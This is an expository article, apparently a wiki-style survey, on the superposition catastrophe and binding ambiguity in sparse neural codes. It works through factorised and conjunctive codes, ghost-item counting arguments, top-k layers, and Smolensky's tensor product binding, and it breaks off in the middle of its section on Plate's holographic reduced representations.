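# The superposition catastrophe and binding ambiguity in sparse neural codes

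## How several active items become indistinguishable

Each layer of a neural network consists of simple elements called units, and each unit carries a single number, its activation. A layer often represents an item, such as an object, a word or a concept, by a particular set of active units. The rule that assigns each item its set is called a code, and a code is sparse if only a small share of the layer's units is active at once. Most codes reuse units, so the same "red" unit may serve for apples, bricks and traffic lights. Reuse reduces the number of units needed and lets a network handle a new combination in terms of familiar parts. But it also causes a problem when several items' patterns are present in one layer at the same time, a condition known as co-activation. The patterns merge into one large set, and nothing in the set marks which units belong together. Neuroscientists and machine-learning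 researchers call this loss the superposition catastrophe. The merged set lacks binding, which is the representation of which features belong to the same item, or which item fills which role.

### Four units, two scenes

Suppose a layer has four units, representing red, blue, square and triangle in that order, and each unit is active exactly when its feature is in view. A red square gives the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue triangle gives (0, 1, 0, 1). When both are in view, all four units are active, giving (1, 1, 1, 1). If the colours are swapped, the blue square gives (0, 1, 1, 0) and the red triangle gives (1, 0, 0, 1), but together they also give (1, 1, 1, 1). Later layers receive only these four numbers, so they must respond to the two scenes identically, regardless of their size or how long they are trained. This is an example of binding ambiguity, in which one activation pattern fits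 two or more groupings of features into items.

The number of items is uncertain too. Two colours and two shapes allow four different objects, and so sixteen possible scenes, including the empty one. The four units produce only ten patterns for these scenes. Nine of the patterns fit one scene each, and the all-active pattern fits the remaining seven: the two pairs above, any three of the objects, or all four.

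Graded activations help only partly. If activations add up instead of stopping at 1, a red square, a blue triangle and a blue square together give (1, 2, 2, 1), which differs from (1, 1, 1, 1), but the two original pairs still have the same sum. Unequal strengths would separate those pairs. A bright blue square of strength 2 with a dim red triangle of strength 1 gives (1, 2, 2, 1), while a bright red square with a dim blue triangle gives (2, 1, 2, 1). But (1, 2, 2, 1) is also the sum for the three equally bright objects, so a later layer could use the strengths only if it already had information about the number of objects.

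Ambiguity can arise when all items share a factorised code, which has separate units for each attribute, such as colour and shape. A single object causes no ambiguity, and neither do two objects that have an attribute in common. A red square and a red triangle, for example, activate the units for red, square and triangle, and only one scene fits. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the ambiguous case with fruit, where a red apple beside a green pear activates the same units as a green apple beside a red pear. They treat this ambiguity as one part of a broader binding problem, which also includes dividing raw input into objects and reasoning with those objects.

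### From Rosenblatt to von der Malsburg

In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the problem in the perceptron, an early learning network. In its basic form, points on an artificial retina feed a large set of association units, which feed a few response units through trainable connections. Rosenblatt imagined a perceptron that had learned to respond (1, 0) to one stimulus and (0, 1) to another, and asked how it would respond if both appeared on the retina together. He argued that if signals ran only forward, the network might equally well give (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1).

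Rosenblatt's Experiment 15 extended this to shape and position. Two response units distinguish triangles from squares, and two more distinguish the top half of the retina from the bottom. The test scenes are a triangle above a square and a square above a triangle. As a remedy, Rosenblatt added fixed feedback connections from every response unit to every association unit, half of them excitatory and half inhibitory, assigned at random. If the scene is a triangle above a square and the "triangle" response happens to come on first, its feedback changes which association units are active. The new active set overlaps more with the units that training strengthened for a triangle at the top than with those for a square at the bottom, so it pushes the position units towards "top". The network should settle on "triangle, top" or "square, bottom", rather than combine the shape of one object with the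 position of the other.

Rosenblatt predicted all this from diagrams of overlapping sets and reported no measurements. The prediction also depended on a special training procedure that forced the correct response on before each correction. He conceded that much of the useful bias would disappear with ordinary error correction, and he went on to propose feedback connections that learn. Even where the scheme works, it describes one object at a time, selected by chance unless a further signal, such as a spoken word, favors one of them. Rosenblatt was much less hopeful in a later chapter on how a perceiver divides a whole scene into objects, including unfamiliar ones. The scheme's selective attention needed familiar objects without overlap or camouflage, and the general problem remained "one of the most severe challenges to all theories of brain mechanisms".

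Most later writers retell a simpler and more pessimistic version of Rosenblatt's experiment. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* (1995), von der Malsburg turned the four response units into four perceptual neurons, which respond to a triangle anywhere, a square anywhere, anything in the upper field and anything in the lower field. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper field responds when the "square" and "upper" neurons are active together. A triangle above a square activates all four perceptual neurons, so the output neuron fires in error. This version leaves out the feedback, which was the point of the original experiment, but it clearly isolates the failure of the forward-only network.

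Christoph von der Malsburg had made the general diagnosis much earlier. His 1981 internal report, *The correlation theory of brain function*, traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to a single deficiency, its inability to express relations between active cells, such as that they represent parts of the same object. He proposed that the timing of neural signals could indicate which cells belong together. In *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), he acknowledged that Legéndy in 1970 and Peter Milner in 1974, in a model of shape recognition, had mentioned binding by synchrony before the 1981 report formulated it as a general principle.

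The term "superposition catastrophe" arrived later in the 1980s, though sources differ slightly on where. Greff and colleagues credit a work from 1986, the year of von der Malsburg's chapter *Am I thinking assemblies?*, whereas von der Malsburg's own 1995 review cites a 1987 chapter on synaptic plasticity. The review defines the catastrophe as the fusion of the feature cells of all the objects in view into one indistinct whole. In this literature, an assembly is a set of neurons that fire together and stand for one thing. Brette's *Rate vs. timing (XII)* notes that when two assemblies are active at once, an observer may be unable to tell whether the neurons form two assemblies or a single big one.

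### Why a unit for every combination is not enough

Replacing the four factorised units with four conjunctive units removes the ambiguity. Each conjunctive unit responds to one combination of features (red and square, red and triangle, blue and square, or blue and triangle), so each of the sixteen scenes has its own pattern. However, conjunctive coding can require many more units. Six attributes with ten values each need 60 factorised units, but a million conjunctive units if every full combination has its own.

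Units for partial combinations reduce the number of units needed, but they move the ambiguity up a level. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn showed this with sentences in their 1988 attack on neural network models of the mind, which von der Malsburg (2023) revisits in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*. The active set {John, loves, Mary} can represent either "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John". Units that combine a person with a role, as in {John-actor, loves, Mary-patient}, settle that case. But if the three units for "Bill hates Sally" are also active, the six units fit both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because no unit connects Mary to the loving or Sally to the hating. Units for whole sentences would remove this ambiguity too, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the number required was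 absurd. They also objected that "Mary-actor" and "Mary-patient" are two different units that share a name only in an observer's labels, so whatever a network learns about Mary in one role does not carry over to the other.

In his 1995 review, von der Malsburg accepts that every neuron responds to some combination of inputs, but argues that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons, so some groupings will always lack a unit of their own. In ordinary layered networks, he writes, training creates the conjunctive units that a particular task needs and suppresses the connections that would cause errors. This can work well, but it takes many examples and, in his account, ties the network to one context. His argument leaves open how many combinations a given task requires, and a network that needs only a few hundred need not fail.

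### Thorpe's four codes

Factorised and conjunctive codes are two points in a wider range of codes. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023), describes four codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, giving sixteen coloured shapes, and each unit is either on or off.

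Thorpe's local code has sixteen conjunctive units, one for each coloured shape. The semi-local code is the factorised code of the red square example, with four colour units and four shape units, and any one object activates one of each. The highly distributed code uses four units and assigns each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern across them, just as four binary digits can label sixteen things. The semi-distributed code lies between the semi-local and highly distributed codes. It keeps colour and shape apart but spreads each attribute over shared units. In Olah's description, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

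Only the local code can represent every possible set of coloured shapes, because sixteen objects can form 65,536 different sets and its sixteen binary units have exactly that many patterns. Eight units have 256 patterns and four have 16, so most sets must share a pattern with others. The semi-local code still identifies which colours and shapes are in view, but not how they are paired. In the semi-distributed code, the colours and shapes themselves can also become ambiguous. Suppose red activates unit A, green A and B, blue B and C, and yellow C. Red with blue then activates A, B and C, and so does green with yellow. In the highly distributed code, the patterns 0101 and 0011 merge into 0111, which is the pattern of a third object.

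Olah points to another advantage of the local code. A later unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. Such a unit cannot do this with the semi-local code, because the weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, so all four weights would sum to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for black and triangle would have to sum to no more than the threshold, as would those for white and circle, so the same four weights would sum to no more than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. The red square problem also arises because two pairs of objects have equal sums, but here the equality limits the readout even when only one object is present. An intermediate nonlinear layer could build the missing conjunctive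 units for a single object, but no later layer can do so for two objects whose patterns have already merged.

A researcher may find it hard to tell which code a trained network uses. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, would easily detect "red" in the local code, although Olah would not say that the code contains a red feature.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

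Olah argues that Thorpe's four codes vary along two separate dimensions rather than on a single scale from local to distributed. One is composition, which represents an object through independent features that combine, as in the semi-local code. The other is feature superposition, which stores more features than a layer has dimensions and which the highly distributed code takes to its limit. Both use the layer's limited set of activity patterns, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A layer of *m* binary units has 2<sup>*m*</sup> patterns. If features can combine freely, *n* of them need 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns, so *m* units can hold at most *m* features. If only one feature occurs at a time, *m* units can hold up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> features, though reading them out then takes a nonlinear step. Most real cases fall in between, because few features are active together and many combinations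 never occur, so a network can use the spare patterns to store more features.

Interpretability researchers usually use "superposition" to mean feature superposition, whereas von der Malsburg's catastrophe concerns co-activation. Either can occur without the other. The red square example is ambiguous even though it has no feature superposition, since it has four units for four features. A highly distributed code that only ever represents one object at a time has extreme feature superposition but no ambiguity. The two do interact, as the merged colours in the semi-distributed code show, because features that share units can become confused when several are active together. But a method that gives each feature stored in superposition its own clean readout would not by that alone recover which features belong to which object, since the red square example is ambiguous even with clean readouts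 for every feature.

### Layers that keep only the strongest units

Some networks enforce sparsity through a top-k layer, which keeps its *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Extend the earlier example to six units, for red, blue, green, square, triangle and circle. A red square and a blue triangle are in view, and the activations before the competition are

(0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2).

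With *k* = 2, the layer keeps 0.9 and 0.8 and puts out (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0).

With *k* = 1, a six-unit top-k layer has only six possible sets of active units, so it works as a local code that can show one thing at a time. With *k* = 2, there are 15 possible sets and each unit belongs to five of them, so a single unit's activity no longer identifies the active set. In that sense the code is combinatorial. A layer of *N* units has "*N* choose *k*" possible sets, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> for 1,000 units with 10 active. These combinations give sparse codes their capacity, but they also make the codes vulnerable to the superposition catastrophe, because the *k* active units might be *k* features of one item or single features of *k* different items, and the top-k operation does not mark which.

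In the six-unit example, setting *k* = 2 keeps enough units to describe one object, but the units kept are red and triangle, and the scene contains no red triangle. The competition has turned an ambiguous pattern into a definite but wrong one. If the activations had been 0.9 for red, 0.8 for square, 0.7 for blue and 0.6 for triangle, the same layer would have kept the red square and dropped the blue triangle, much as Rosenblatt's feedback network was meant to settle on one object and exclude the other. With *k* = 4, all four units stay active and the original ambiguity remains.

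These numbers and codes are set by hand, but a network trained with a top-k layer can change its code. It might devote units to the combinations that matter for its task, or make the patterns of different items distinct enough that they are rarely confused. Does hard competition among units then remove the ambiguity, leave it unchanged, or make it worse?

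## What counting arguments show about overlapping sparse codes

Co-activation can cause three types of error, and whether competition among units helps depends on the type. A ghost is an absent item whose units are all active because of the items that are present. A wrong pairing occurs when the features are right but a later layer assigns them to the wrong items. An omission occurs when a layer with a limit on its activity drops some or all of an item's units. Simple calculations show that extra width removes ghosts very quickly but doesn't reduce wrong pairings in a factorised code, and that limiting activity reduces ghosts but increases omissions.

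### Ghosts in random codes

Suppose each item activates a random *k* of a layer's *N* units, and *m* items are present. One item leaves a given unit inactive with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so all *m* items leave it inactive with probability (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>. An absent item becomes a ghost if the others happen to activate all *k* of its units. The probability of this is about

(1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

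In a layer of 100 units where each of 10,000 items has a code of five active units, two items together activate about a tenth of the units. Any particular absent item then has a chance of about 9 in a million of being a ghost, meaning that all five of its units are active, and the expected number of ghosts is about 0.09. Ten items activate about 40 units, which raises the chance to about 1 in 100. A later layer that detects fully active patterns would then respond to about 104 ghosts on average, along with the ten real items.

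The formula is approximate because it treats an item's *k* units as independent. In *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988) give a more accurate formula, which they credit to Joseph Tebelskis. It yields 0.03 ghosts for two items and 92 for ten.

Extra width reduces these numbers quickly, especially if each item's pattern grows along with the layer. The simple formula gives the following values for 10,000 codes:

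| Units (*N*) | Active units per item (*k*) | Expected ghosts, 2 items | Expected ghosts, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.09 | 104 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.003 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 10 | less than 0.000001 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 15 | less than 0.000001 | 0.01 |

If every item keeps using 5% of the units, doubling the width squares the probability that an absent item is a ghost. Changing *k* alone helps much less, because larger patterns are harder to cover by accident but also activate more of the layer. With 100 units and ten items, the best choice is *k* = 6, which still gives about 96 ghosts.

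Rosenfeld and Touretzky studied memories that hold several symbols at once by activating all of their patterns together. They calculated that a memory with *N* units that holds *m* symbols at once can have a vocabulary of roughly 0.0086 × e<sup>0.468*N*/*m*</sup> symbols. This assumes the optimal pattern size and a 1% chance of any ghost, a symbol that appears to be present but was never stored. With a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols, a memory needs about 300 units to hold ten at a time and about 600 to hold twenty. The number of symbols it can hold at once therefore grows in proportion to *N* for a given vocabulary, while the vocabulary can grow exponentially with *N* for a given *m*.

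They also tested a memory whose patterns were not fully random. DCPS, a neural network that Touretzky built with Geoffrey Hinton to apply if-then rules, stored triples of letters in 2,000 units. Its vocabulary had 15,625 triples, and triples with letters in common tended to share units. Over 10,000 trials with random triples, the chance of a ghost reached 1% at 48 stored triples, compared with a predicted 51 for a random code. This structure therefore reduced capacity only slightly, although a set of very similar triples might have reduced it more.

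A later layer generally cannot distinguish a ghost from a real item, since both have all their units active. However, Rosenfeld and Touretzky point out that there are no ghosts if every fully active pattern contains a unit found in no other fully active pattern.

Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, derive the same approximation for a model of the neocortex. They note that it resembles the error rate of a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an element belongs to a set. In a layer of 1,024 units holding 20 patterns, a new random pattern of two units has about a 1 in 680 chance of being a ghost, compared with about 1 in 5 billion for a pattern of 20 units. If the readout tolerates noise by accepting an item when only 18 of its 20 units are active, the rate rises to about 1 in 4 million.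 Doubling the width to 2,048 units more than compensates, reducing the rate to 1 in 223 billion.

### Codes that rule ghosts out

Designers of document catalogues had met the same problem decades earlier. In one system, each document had a card with notches along its edge, and each subject term had its own pattern of notches. The card carried the notches of all the document's terms. A search for a term picked out every card with that term's notches, including cards that had them only because of other terms. These errors were called "false drops". The systems in use chose the notches at random, so some combinations of terms were bound to produce false drops. Kautz and Singleton (1964), in *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, looked for patterns that would prevent them entirely, as long as no card had more than *m* terms.

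Their basic method limits the overlap between patterns. If any two patterns share at most λ units, then *m* items can cover at most *m*λ units of another item's pattern, so a ghost is impossible if *k* is greater than *m*λ. In one example, nine units carry twelve patterns of three units each, and no two patterns share more than one unit. Two items can cover at most two of a third item's three units, so they never create a ghost.

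One of their general constructions can handle the vocabulary of 10,000. It divides 483 units into 21 blocks of 23, and each pattern has one active unit per block. There are 12,167 patterns, and any two agree in at most two blocks, so ten items can cover at most 20 of another item's 21 units. Guaranteeing no ghosts this way takes 483 units, compared with about 300 for random patterns with a 1% chance of a ghost. For twenty items, the same construction needs 1,681 units, compared with about 600 for random patterns.

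Very small patterns cannot give this guarantee for a large vocabulary. Kautz and Singleton proved that an item with no more than *m* active units must have at least one unit that no other item uses, because otherwise *m* other items could cover it, one unit each. With five units per item and ten items present, a layer of 100 units could therefore rule out ghosts for at most 100 items.

A code that allows ghosts can still be readable if the reader knows the number of items. Kautz and Singleton give the patterns 1100, 0011 and 0110. The first two together give 1111, so the third is a ghost. No other pair gives 1111, so a reader who knows there are exactly two items can identify them. Without that knowledge, the reader can't tell whether the third item is present, because all three together also give 1111.

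### How much information the layer can hold

A more basic limit applies to every code. A later layer can distinguish two sets of items only if they produce different patterns. There are about 2.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways to choose ten items from 10,000, but 100 on/off units have only about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> patterns. On average, each pattern would have to represent more than 2,000 different sets of ten. Replacing the random patterns with better ones would therefore not let the 100-unit layer distinguish every set of ten. There are only about 50 million pairs of items, far fewer than the number of available patterns.

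The same kind of count quantifies Olah's trade-off between composition and feature superposition. If at most *m* of *n* features are active together, a layer needs at least about *m* log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/*m*) binary units, compared with *n* units if the features can combine freely. For a fixed *m*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units.

The same count does not apply to units with graded activations, because each can take many values. But compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, gives a condition of nearly the same form. In this setting, each feature has a direction in the layer's activation space, and the layer holds the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that a suitable method can recover the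 active features and their strengths if *N* exceeds a constant times *m* log(*n*/*m*). The standard theory assumes that the directions are known, but a researcher studying a trained network usually has to estimate them too, for instance by sparse coding, which looks for directions that explain many activations with few features each.

The required width also depends on how the features are read out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two features stored in a single dimension. A readout with a threshold can recover both almost perfectly if they are rarely active, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. One way to store them is to represent one feature with positive values and the other with negative values. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel out and leave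 no signal in the layer, so the scheme works only because the two are rarely active together.

The survey reports that, with more features, a single linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to the square of *m* to work for every combination of active features, while methods that search for a sparse solution need a width proportional to *m*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that a width of about *m* log *n* is also enough for a linear readout that only has to succeed with high probability on a given input. Superimposed codes have a similar gap, since the required width grows roughly with the square of *m* for the guaranteed construction above and in proportion to *m* for random patterns.

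### Why width does not fix wrong pairings

All of these results concern recovering a set. If its members are separate features such as red, blue, square and triangle, recovering the set perfectly still does not determine which color goes with which shape.

Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, prove this for any factorised code whose responses to items add up. Their proof concerns the value and position of two offers in a study of monkeys' choices, but it applies equally to colours and shapes. Let *f*(red) be the pattern that the colour red contributes to the layer, and *g*(square) the pattern that the shape contributes. These patterns can be of any size and can overlap. A red square and a blue triangle give

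*f*(red) + *g*(square) + *f*(blue) + *g*(triangle).

A red triangle and a blue square give

*f*(red) + *g*(triangle) + *f*(blue) + *g*(square).

The two sums contain the same four terms, so their difference is zero. On/off units give the same result because both scenes activate the same set of units. Adding units or making the patterns sparser changes *f* and *g*, but the terms still cancel. Applying a top-*k* operation to the sum does not help either, since identical inputs give identical outputs (or, if ties are broken at random, the same range of outputs for both scenes).

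The number of possible groupings grows rapidly. Suppose *m* items have *d* attributes each, and no two items share a value. If we identify each item by one attribute, such as colour, we can assign the *m* values of each remaining attribute to the items in *m*! ways. The total is (*m*!)<sup>*d*−1</sup>. Two items with two attributes have two groupings, three items with three attributes have 36, and ten items with two attributes have 3,628,800.

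This formula assumes that every item has one value for each attribute. If items can have different numbers of features, other groupings may also fit. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, give the example of one item with features a and b and another with b and c. With on/off units, this pair activates the same units as one item with a and c and another with b alone.

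Wrong pairings also produce ghosts that a wider layer cannot remove. When ten objects with ten different colours and ten different shapes are present, the units for all 100 colour-shape combinations are active, and the 90 combinations absent from the scene are ghosts. A wider layer would make such coincidences rare in a random code, but here every feature of each ghost is present in the scene.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the loss in terms of information. They distinguish a feature code, which lists the features in a scene, from an object code, which lists the objects. Anyone who knows the objects also knows their features, but the reverse is not true, so the paper measures binding as the information a layer carries about the object code beyond what the feature code provides. This quantity is zero if the layer's activity depends only on which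 features are present. If all possible pairings are equally likely, one bit is missing for the two pairings in the red square example, and about 21.8 bits are missing for ten objects with different colours and shapes.

### How many conjunctive features are enough

A small change to the code can restore the missing bit in the red square example. If the layer has a fifth unit for red squares, the two scenes give (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). In general, Johnston and colleagues add a conjunctive term *h* to the response, which depends on the colour and shape together. The two scenes then differ by

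*h*(red, square) + *h*(blue, triangle) − *h*(red, triangle) − *h*(blue, square).

A readout can find the right pairing if this difference is large compared with the noise. The conjunctive part can be modest, and the layer can keep its factorised part.

However, a readout that has learned to recognise red from squares may work less well on triangles if the response to red depends strongly on shape. In the analysis by Johnston and colleagues, the rate of wrong pairings depends on the size of the conjunctive part, while errors on new combinations increase with the conjunctive part and decrease with the factorised part. Both error rates can be low at once, but the range of codes that achieve this shrinks as the number of attributes or values increases.

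The conjunctive units must also detect that two features belong to the same item, which is harder than detecting that both are present somewhere. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that if only a few of *n* features are active at once, a layer can detect every pair of co-occurring features with about *n*<sup>2/3</sup> units, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of one unit for each of roughly *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 pairs. These units do not solve the pairing problem, because a unit that detects "red and square" also responds to a scene with a red triangle and a blue square. A network has to form its conjunctions while it still has some information that separates the items, such as their positions.

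Broadly tuned conjunctive units can fail in a similar way. In simulations in *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory*, even when 98% of the units were conjunctive, wrong pairings were common if items were closer together than the range of feature values that one conjunctive unit responds to. They became rare once each item had such a range to itself.

Covering every pair of features takes far fewer units than covering every complete item. The earlier example, with six attributes of ten values each, needed a million units for full combinations. It has 15 pairs of attributes, each with 100 pairs of values, so 1,500 units cover every pair. If no two items share a value, these units are enough to recover every item, because each colour occurs with only one shape, one size and so on. If items share values, ghosts can appear again. A large red square, a small red triangle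 and a small blue square together activate the units for "red square", "small red" and "small square", which are all the pairs in a small red square, even though that item is absent. Units for triples would remove this ghost, but covering every triple takes 20,000 units.

Mel and Fiser (2000), in *Minimizing binding errors using learned conjunctive features*, studied how many conjunctive features a recogniser needs to identify several objects without first separating them. Their features respond wherever they occur in the visual field, so a feature from one object can combine with a feature from another. In their model, the error rate depends on the number of objects to be distinguished, the number of features, the complexity of each object and the amount of other material in view. No fixed number of conjunctive features therefore prevents binding errors, and a set that is adequate for one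 or two objects may fail in a crowded scene.

Mel and Fiser tested the model on text, with words as the objects. A recogniser that uses adjacent pairs of letters can distinguish "dog" from "god", although the two words have the same letters. But if "car" and "hat" are both in view, the pairs "ca" and "at" are present, and the recogniser may wrongly detect "cat". In their simulations, the model matched the measured recognition rates well across a wide range of word lengths, feature counts and amounts of clutter, once they had corrected for some letter combinations being more common than others and tending to occur together.

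They then used the model to choose features one at a time, picking the one most likely to distinguish a word from its surroundings. The resulting sets were small and consisted mostly of conjunctions of a few elements. This is encouraging for the conjunctive approach, since resource-intensive high-order units seem to be needed only in a minority of cases. But the selection relied on the statistics of text, and a domain in which features combine more freely would have fewer regularities to exploit.

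### What a limit on activity removes

The ghost formula assumes that the layer can activate every unit its items require, but a top-*k* layer can activate only *k*. In the 100-unit example, ten items would activate about 40 units, so a layer that keeps only five must drop about 35.

Suppose first that two items are equally strong and share no units, and that small random differences decide which five of their ten units survive. In about four cases out of five, three of the surviving units belong to one item and two to the other. All five belong to the same item less than 1% of the time. Full ghosts almost disappear, because the chance that five random survivors match the complete pattern of any of the other 9,998 items is only about 1 in 7,500. But a readout that requires complete patterns would usually miss both real items.

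A more lenient readout could accept an item if three of its five units are active. Three units known to belong together would nearly identify the item, because an average of only about 0.6 other patterns contain the same three. But the layer does not mark which three belong together, and there are ten ways to choose three units from five. As a result, about six absent items also pass the test on average, so the lenient readout lets in partial ghosts even though the limit on activity has removed the full ones.

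With ten items, the competition favors the least informative units. If the items have equal strength and their inputs add up, about nine of the 100 units receive input from two or more items. These units have the highest activations, so the five that stay active will usually be among them. Each of the nine belongs to at least two of the items present and to about 500 of the 10,000 patterns in the vocabulary. A layer that keeps 50 units active would have room for all ten items, but it would also bring back the ghosts.

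A limit can also be gradual. The model in *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory* holds a population's total activity constant and divides it among the remembered items. As more items are added, each item's share shrinks and recall becomes less precise, but no item has to be lost completely.

Unequal strengths can tag the items, as with the bright and dim objects in the four-unit example. If the red square has strength *a* and the blue triangle has strength *b*, swapping the shapes while the colours keep their strengths changes the layer's activity by

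(*a* − *b*) × (*g*(square) − *g*(triangle)).

This is zero when the strengths are equal, the case that Johnston and colleagues' proof covers. The tag works only if *a* and *b* differ enough to stand out from the noise and all the features of an item share its strength. The second condition is hard to meet because in most networks a feature's activation also reflects how clearly that feature is visible.

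More items require more strength levels. Three items with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 can still be confused, because a unit with activation 3 could belong to the third item alone or to the first two together. Doubling the strength for each item (1, 2, 4 and so on) avoids this ambiguity, but ten items would then need strengths from 1 to 512.

In a top-*k* layer, strength also determines which units survive. If two items have strengths of 2 and 1 and the layer keeps only five units, the stronger item keeps its entire pattern and the weaker one disappears, apart from any units they share. If the layer keeps ten, both patterns survive and can still be separated by their difference in strength.

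## Binding with tensor products and holographic reduced representations

Conjunctive units can preserve the pairing of features, but a designer who assigns them one by one has to decide in advance which combinations will matter. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a general rule for computing the activations of conjunctive units from the activations for any two things, including pairs the network has never encountered. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of neural networks. Later researchers looked for versions of the rule that need far fewer units.

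### Smolensky's tensor product

The method describes a structure as a list of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the roles are the three positions and their fillers are a, b and a. Every filler has a vector *f*, which is a list of activations, and every role has a vector *r*. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every element of *f* by every element of *r*. The result is a matrix, the outer product or tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*, with *f*<sub>i</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub> in row *i* and column *j*. The network then adds up the matrices for all the bindings:

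*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub> + …

For the coloured shapes, let the colours be fillers and the shapes be roles, and give each a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and triangle is (0, 1). The two scenes give these matrices:

| | Red square and blue triangle | Red triangle and blue square |
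|---|---|---|
| Red row (square, triangle) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue row (square, triangle) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The feature vectors still have the same sums in both scenes, but the matrices differ because each of their four entries is a conjunctive unit. The top left entry, for example, represents red and square together. Two red squares would make that entry 2, so the matrix also counts repeated items.

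A later layer can recover a filler by unbinding it from its role. To find the colour of the square, it multiplies the matrix by the vector for square. With one-hot vectors, the product is the column for square, which is (1, 0), or red, in one scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the other.

Role vectors that overlap cause interference. Suppose triangle is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The matrix for the red square and blue triangle then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the vector for square gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 of blue. Smolensky proved that a corrected vector gives exact recovery if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The corrected vector for square must have a dot product of 1 with square and 0 with triangle. Here it is (1, −0.75), and multiplying the matrix by it gives exactly (1, 0), which is red.

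Exact recovery requires at least as many role units as roles. When roles outnumber role units, errors grow gradually. For random role vectors of length 1 with *N* elements, Smolensky calculated that the unwanted fillers together become as large as the correct one after about 1 + √(π(*N* − 1)/2) bindings, or about 13 for 100 role units and 26 for 400. He considered this estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of errors that would partly cancel.

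### Two ways to lose the pairing again

Like other conjunctive codes, the tensor product has to be computed for each item before the items merge. If both colours are active, (1, 1), and both shapes are active, (1, 1), their outer product has a 1 in all four entries, regardless of which colour belongs to which shape. Smolensky's networks avoid this by binding one pair at a time, or by giving each pair its own groups of input units, and then adding the products on a shared set of binding units. Both methods need an earlier process to group the features.

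The choice of roles matters too. It may seem natural to say that red fills the role "colour" and square fills the role "shape". But both scenes then give

red ⊗ colour + blue ⊗ colour + square ⊗ shape + triangle ⊗ shape,

and the ambiguity returns. Smolensky shows the same failure with strings. If the roles are "first position" and "second position", the strings "ab" and "cd" together give the same sum as "ad" and "cb". If the role is instead "followed by b" or "followed by d", the sums differ, because each binding contains both letters of a string. The colour-shape matrices above work for the same reason. A binding has to connect the features of an item to each other, or to a label that belongs to that item alone.

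The main drawback of the method is the number of units it needs. Binding two vectors of *N* elements takes *N*<sup>2</sup> units, or 10,000 for *N* = 100. Binding that pair to a role in a larger structure takes a million, and every further level of nesting multiplies the number by another 100. Some earlier networks had already reduced the number by leaving units out. Smolensky shows that the letter triples in DCPS, the rule-applying network described earlier, amount to a tensor product of three letter vectors with most of the entries removed.

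### Plate's holographic reduced representations

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compressed the outer product back into a vector of the original size. The operation is called circular convolution, written ⊛ here. It combines two vectors *c* and *x* into a vector *t* with elements

*t*<sub>j</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>j−1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>N−1</sub>*x*<sub>j−N+1</sub>,

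where the subscripts wrap around, so that *x*<sub>−1</sub> means *x*<sub>N−1</sub>. With three elements, this gives

*t*<sub>0</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

*t*<sub>1</sub> = *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

*t*<sub>2</sub> = *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>.

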